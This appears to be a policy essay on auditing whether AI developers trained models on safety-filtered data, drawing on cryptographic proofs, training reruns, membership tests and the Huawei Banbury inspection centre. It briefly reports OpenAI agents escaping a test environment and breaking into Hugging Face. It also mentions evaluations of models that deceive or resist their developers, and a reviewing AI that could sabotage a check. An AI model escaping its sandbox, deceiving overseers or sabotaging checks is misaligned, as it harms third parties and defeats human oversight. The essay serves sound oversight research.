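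For a filter, the developer would prove, roughly, that every document under a given root scores below the threshold, and that training on those documents from given starting weights produces a model with a given fingerprint. This single proof would cover both links. However, the training method might not stay secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) says that the public procedure for checking the proof essentially contains the method.

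Proofs of training are hard to scale to large models. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, and according to Liu and Sharma, it needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. For larger models, proofs have so far been possible mainly for fine-tuning, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls the natural starting point because only a small set of added weights changes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving as many steps as there were in Open-1B's training would take about eight months, and pretraining steps are much bigger than fine-tuning steps.

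Fine-tuning proofs could still be useful for data added late in development. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines records of which datasets the developer was allowed to use with proofs of which batches it used. An auditor could use this method for fine-tuning and other methods for pretraining.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a more ambitious design in June 2026. An earlier estimate was that proving a complete training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. Under their design, the developer would avoid this by proving only random samples. The developer would first commit to its dataset, starting weights, model design and a list of promises, which could include a fingerprint of its data filter. During training, the chips would produce fingerprints of intermediate results, and separate devices would record the network traffic. The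 auditor would then pick random steps, and random numbers within them, for the developer to prove. If the auditor picks 4,605 numbers, an error that affects at least 1 per cent of all the numbers has at most about a 1 in 10^20 chance of going undetected, by the same formula as before.

The paper estimates that this design would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Nobody has built it, and the paper lists thirteen open problems. The design doesn't yet cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, reinforcement learning (training by reward after pretraining), or runs spread over several data centres. The paper also says that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each weight, for a model with a million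 weights or more. This seems to contradict the paper's own account of zkDL, unless the claim is only about proofs of the chips' actual rounded arithmetic. Earlier systems prove a simplified version of that arithmetic.

The design is also harder to apply to filters, because it checks the content of the data by running a public classifier on sampled documents. A developer that keeps its classifier secret would have to publish it or find another way to check the content.

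### Testing the finished model

An auditor can check the fingerprint of the weights of the model serving users, much as inspectors check programs in casinos. This is quick, but it only shows that the audited model is the one in use. To learn something about the training data from the weights, the auditor has to test what the model can do.

Tests for hazardous knowledge take little compute, and a developer can allow them without handing over its model's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of how well a committed model performs on text that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation covered so far took 131 seconds to prove. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted, because the proof doesn't cover training.

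Deciding what score to expect is harder. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by 2.9 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.5 points in either direction, so the drop was only about twice the noise. The researchers could compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one, but the auditor of a commercial model usually has one score and no way of knowing what the same model would have scored without the filter.

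The effect of a filter also varies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites one ineffective attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. When a filter is ineffective, the model behaves much the same with or without it, so testing the model can't show whether the developer used the filter.

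A model trained on correctly filtered data can also produce unsafe output. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained only on pictures that had passed a safety filter still produced unsafe images 16.6 per cent of the time. With the strictest filter available to the researchers, the figure fell only to 13.6 per cent. Further training on a collection that contained nothing unsafe raised the rates again. Language models may behave differently.

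Membership tests look for traces of particular documents in a model. A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on. Choi and colleagues found that this effect is strongest just after the model has trained on a document and then fades. With access to the checkpoints, they could detect when a developer had left out data it claimed to have used. Their tests needed about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training. The tests could not detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test.

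An auditor of a filter is better placed, because the filter produces a list of rejected documents. If the model shows signs of having trained on them, something went wrong. Without checkpoints, though, the signs are faint. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov et al., 2025) applied one of the strongest known tests to models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. Given one document from the training data and one from outside it, the test identified the training document less than 70 per cent of the time in practical settings, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test also required training many other models for comparison, which nobody could afford to do for a leading model.

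Averaging over many rejected documents would help, and might well reveal that a developer had skipped the filter altogether. But if only 5 per cent of the rejected documents got in, the average would shift by a twentieth as much, and the auditor would need about 400 times as many documents to detect the shift. The result could also mislead, because a rejected document may share whole passages with documents that passed the filter.

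Tests of the finished model are therefore best used to flag possible problems. For pretraining, the most practical way to establish both links today is probably to seal the corpus, run the filter over it again and have the developer rerun training segments that the auditor picks, on the developer's own type of chip. The largest models in the pretraining experiments described here have about 2 billion weights, so there are only estimates of how well this method would work on a leading model.

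| Method | What it links | What must be trusted | Cost | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running the filter again over the sealed corpus | Filter to corpus | The auditor, with access to the corpus | At most about the cost of the first filtering | Usable now |
| Auditor present at the filtering | Filter to corpus | The auditor | Staff time for every new data source | Usable now |
| Approximate segment reruns (Choi and colleagues) | Corpus to weights, within a tolerance | The auditor, with access to data, code and weights | 1.3% of training computation for the statistical tests, plus the reruns | Reruns tested with 124 million weights, statistical tests with up to 1 billion |
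| Exact reruns on any hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | Corpus to weights, for the steps checked | The library that fixes the calculations | About 5 times normal training | 1.61 billion weights |
| Continuous record with random replays (Liu and Sharma) | Corpus to weights | A program on the developer's machine | Up to 1.19 times normal training time | 2 billion weights |
| Attested hardware | Filter to corpus to weights, in principle | The chip maker and its keys | No public figure for pretraining a leading model | Hardware on sale, no known attested run of a leading model |
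| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Corpus to weights, and possibly the filter | The cryptography | About 250 seconds per fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights in fine-tuning; design for 405 billion unbuilt |
| Tests for hazardous knowledge | Weights to a score | The choice of questions and the expected score | Low | In use, but weak evidence of filtering |
| Membership tests | Particular documents to weights | A fair set of documents for comparison | High for the strongest tests | Up to 1 billion weights, with limited accuracy |

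## What would a similar inspection body for training data need?

To carry out the practical checks on a data filter, an auditor must see the developer's corpus, training code and checkpoints. Huawei gave British inspectors comparable access to its secrets, but no published proposal for AI inspection appears to use the Banbury centre as a model, so this comparison seems to be new and specialists have not yet reviewed it.

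### What AI inspection has borrowed from instead

Most proposals borrow from arms control and nuclear power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which provides for 18 on-site inspections a year, and the tamper-evident seals that international inspectors put on nuclear materials. Huawei has been mentioned as a warning, as when Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies called Chinese AI models "like Huawei on steroids" in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

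Banbury is in one respect a better precedent than nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors can count warheads or weigh uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in an AI data centre would find "no physical traces" that separate permitted computations from forbidden ones. The engineers in Banbury had the same difficulty because they had to match one set of files to another.

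AI's closest equivalent to the centre is only a few weeks old. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who would work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the idea to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail.

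| | Huawei's centre | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Permanent | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Who pays | Huawei | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Who approves the staff | Government vetting | OpenAI |
| Who decides what to inspect | The NCSC, apart from the contract that limited it in 2020 | OpenAI rules on any request beyond the agreed access |
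| Who gets the full findings | The NCSC, operators and Huawei | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| What the public gets | A yearly report with no confidential annex | A report that OpenAI can ask to redact, with nothing on internal-only models |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. The programme mostly concerns whether models deceive or resist their developers, not how OpenAI filters data. Still, it shows what terms a leading developer will accept when no law requires it to.

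### Money and the secure room

Britain let Huawei continue to employ the inspectors mainly because Huawei's confidentiality agreements with its suppliers made it hard to show code to outsiders. An AI developer could give the same reason, since it may license text from publishers and train on its users' conversations. But GCHQ vetted the Huawei centre's staff, and a government-funded audit examined the company's influence over the centre. A privately run AI inspectorate would have neither safeguard. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who don't belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on their findings.

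Transluce can work unpaid for six weeks, but a permanent body needs a steady income. A levy on all large developers, paid into a public fund, would prevent any one company from controlling the inspectors' salaries. Legislators could give the inspectors a right to see licensed material despite the confidentiality agreements.

The inspection room would need little storage. Ten trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard disks. Copying the data is the harder problem, because it duplicates other people's copyrighted work and private messages. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, lists copyright claims and harm to privacy among the risks of outside access.

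The set of documents the filter rejected is worse, because it gathers the most dangerous material in the corpus in one place. A flaw in a Huawei base station stopped being dangerous once every operator had installed the fix, but there is no fix for a document that explains how to grow a virus. The developer should probably keep both on its own site, on machines that let inspectors see scores, counts and fingerprints but not copy text out. A few vetted biologists could open the rejected documents when a decision looked wrong.

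Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have to protect their own secrets, such as unpublished test sets. Suppose an auditor tests a filter with 500 hazardous documents that the developer has never seen. If the developer gets hold of them, it can adjust the filter to catch those 500 and little else. OpenAI supplies the on-site devices for Transluce's pilot. Under the same arrangement, a filter auditor would load its secret test onto the developer's equipment.

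Banbury also inspected only Huawei, so it never had to keep one company's secrets from another. An AI inspectorate would have to, because it would visit competitors. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), companies and evaluators have discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to the whole inspectorate would bring back one of Banbury's weaknesses, that nobody could say whether Huawei was worse than its rivals.

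### Choosing what to inspect, and getting it in time

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI's new pilot is somewhat freer, because METR is to set its own priorities within one large training run.

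Letting the auditor choose segments from only part of the data is better than giving it no choice for most purposes, but it can ruin a check on a filter. If the auditor can draw any segment, rerunning the filter on 300 random ones has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a problem that affects 1 per cent of all segments. If the developer may exclude one data source as too sensitive, and the unfiltered documents are all in that source, the chance falls to zero, however many other segments the auditor reruns.

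Late delivery would also do more damage than it did in Banbury, because evidence about a training run disappears. Engineers in Banbury could still examine a base station in June if it should have arrived in May. But developers delete checkpoints to save space, and an auditor who seals a corpus after the run has started can't be sure that it is the one in use. OpenAI's latest training data for GPT-6 Astra dates from four weeks before the model went on sale in the European Union, so a 12-week deadline like Huawei's, counted from that date, would have expired about eight weeks after the launch.

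Deadlines would have to follow the stages of training. The developer would hand over the root of the corpus before the first training step, give notice before adding a data source, and keep the checkpoints until the auditor had drawn its sample. It would also help to count a missing checkpoint as a failed check. Otherwise, the developer could benefit from losing one that would have failed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which suits this work much better than an annual visit.

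### Who hears about a failure

The centre's reports went straight to the operators, who could respond to a flaw, for example by changing how their networks handled the faulty equipment. People who use a chatbot, or who might suffer from a weapon built with its help, have no such option. A government agency with biological expertise and the companies that host the model would be best placed to act. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, they need to hear about any flaw before publication.

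Under Transluce's terms, the complete findings stay within OpenAI's governance. That may be acceptable in a pilot on how well a company tests its models, but it would not be for a filter the public relies on, because the company would control the only full account of any failure on its part.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters reported a month later that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Banbury's practice supports some delay for flaws that attackers could exploit, but not a company veto over publication.

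Apollo Research negotiated better protection. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned in conversation that one folder had skipped the filter, and OpenAI did not confirm it, the evaluators would have to find the folder themselves before they could report it. The NCSC's discovery in Shanghai, where its specialists watched engineers query the live database, would probably have met this condition.

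A filter report could be quite informative without helping anyone evade the filter. It could state the root of the corpus, the share of documents that the approved filter would still have removed, how many segments were rerun, and how many failed.

### What could the auditor withhold?

Huawei had a commercial reason to tolerate the centre, since Britain could restrict its sales. The company also opened "transparency centres" in Canada, Germany, Belgium, the United Arab Emirates and China, but Fortune's *Huawei pioneered a model for ensuring its telecom tech was trustworthy* (2023) notes that only the British centre had a government partner. That partner could publish damaging findings and advise ministers on whether to keep buying from Huawei, but the threat did not get the company to write better code.

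An AI evaluator who works by invitation has almost nothing to withhold from the company, and the company can withdraw the invitation. A commenter on the forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* considers the fear of losing access a much better criticism of evaluators than their personal ties to the companies. That seems right, because evaluators who worry about being let back in may censor themselves without any pressure from the company.

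The auditor's natural sanction would be to refuse to confirm that a model was trained on the filtered corpus. This would matter if somebody required the confirmation. A regulator could demand it before a developer sells a model or publishes its weights, and a government department or insurer could make it a condition of a contract. Under a milder rule, developers could release what they like but could not cite filtering as a safeguard without the auditor's confirmation. That rule would be a small burden on an honest developer, and it would put some pressure on a developer that uses its filter to justify an open release.

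Governments may find it easier to act against foreign developers than their own, as Britain eventually did with Huawei. An article in Just Security lists measures that American officials have floated against Chinese models, from a ban in government systems to emergency powers over commercial transactions. It also says that many American companies already use open-source Chinese models. British ministers could order operators to remove Huawei's equipment by 2027, but an equivalent order for downloaded weights would be very hard to enforce.

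### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The AI Act also requires developers, with some exceptions for open-source models, to document how they cleaned and filtered their training data and to give the Commission that documentation on request. A determined official could probably use these powers to ask whether a particular training run used the filtered corpus. But the Act doesn't require developers to seal a corpus or keep the checkpoints for a rerun, so the official might get a description of the filter but no way to test it.

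The Union's code of practice for these models also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define "appropriate".

An Illinois law will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). How closely auditors examine training data may depend on what each developer has promised in its safety framework. Auditors can check whether a developer has kept a promise to filter its data, but they may not examine filtering at all if the developer never promised it.

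California's law relies on developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues say the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Even the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a mandatory report, so a training run that quietly skipped its data filter almost certainly wouldn't either.

Government testing is voluntary and concentrates on finished models, which are poor evidence of filtering. The results can also be slow to reach the public. A former American official recalls in Just Security that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

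None of these arrangements requires anyone to show that an approved filter was used in the real training run. OpenAI says assessors in its voluntary pilot may receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. An auditor would need these materials to rerun a segment of the training run, but none of the four organisations has the job of checking a filter.

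### The case against

One objection to such a body is its cost. The centre needed almost 40 people for one company, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspection is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. An inspectorate could save money by covering only developers that rely on filtering to justify a release. If a training run cost $500 million (an invented figure), rerunning 1 per cent of it would add about $5 million, plus the cost of storage and staff.

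The inspection body could not save much work by asking the model more questions instead of examining its inner layers. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit 1,500 simple classifiers by judging whether a developer had reported a classifier's real answer or its answer to a different input. Access to the classifiers' inner layers was decisive. The classifiers were tiny compared with a language model, but the experiment resembles the problem here because in both cases the auditor is trying to detect a substitution.

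Critics worry more about capture. Bak-Coleman finds the same names and funders across the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, and cites a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. The forum commenter replies that people also move between Wall Street and its regulators because expertise is rare, and that critics should point to particular bad decisions. The Banbury centre's history partly supports both sides. John Suffolk opened the centre as a government official and later represented Huawei on the centre's appointments panel, yet the centre kept producing findings that hurt Huawei. It helped that government specialists received the findings directly and had the final say on the Board.

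Developers worry about leaks. The Register's *Roses are red, so is ketchup, 'naked' Huawei tells its critics* (2019) quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, as saying the company was "naked" before the centre. No theft of Huawei's code from the centre in Banbury seems to have become public. That is mildly encouraging, but the staff had the same clearance as intelligence officers, and more people would want to steal a training corpus. Fingerprints and automated checks reduce the risk because most inspectors would never need to read the text.

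The objection that an inspectorate could give false reassurance is harder to answer, because the Oversight Board's most confident reports rested on incomplete code. The warning in the title of a Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), already applied in 2015. An inspectorate could guard against this mistake by giving separate verdicts on the filter, the corpus and the training run, and by writing "not shown" wherever it had not made the comparison, though ministers might still quote only the good verdict.

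Huawei was slow to correct the faults found in Banbury, and AI developers replace their models within months. They also can't patch a model the way operators patched a base station. If unfiltered documents get into the training data, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before they entered and train again, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which is less reliable. A yearly report would arrive far too late. An auditor who checked segments during the run might catch the error after a few days, when going back would still be affordable.

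These difficulties help explain why the most ambitious audits are still only proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, the highest of which includes short-notice inspections and monitoring designed to catch active deception. The paper describes this level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Would AI inspectors solve the staffing problem?

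The Huawei centre in Banbury could never hire enough people who had the skills and could pass the vetting. AI models can now read code and text at a scale no team could match. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 300,000 working years to read 10 trillion tokens. At a hypothetical price of ten cents per million tokens, a model could read them for $1 million, and nobody would have to look at the hazardous parts.

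*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a similar use, in which an AI would screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only rule breaches to human inspectors, without revealing trade secrets. The paper mentions that the reviewing AI might be tricked or might sabotage the check, and that outside inspectors would have to verify that the right review happened every time it should. This second difficulty is the same one inspectors face with the filter, except that they would be checking their own software.

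Even an AI that read every document in the filtered corpus and every line of the filter could not tell from them whether a developer had trained its model on that corpus. Suppose two developers start with the same raw corpus and correctly run the same approved filter. The first trains its model on the filtered corpus. The second stores the filtered corpus in a folder for the auditor and trains on the raw one. The AI would find the same documents and the same filter at both companies.

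AI could still help with the tedious work that took up so much of the engineers' time in Banbury. It could reconstruct a training environment from incomplete records, look for discrepancies in document counts, and investigate why a rerun came out differently. But the auditor would need checkpoints from the actual run and a corpus sealed before training.
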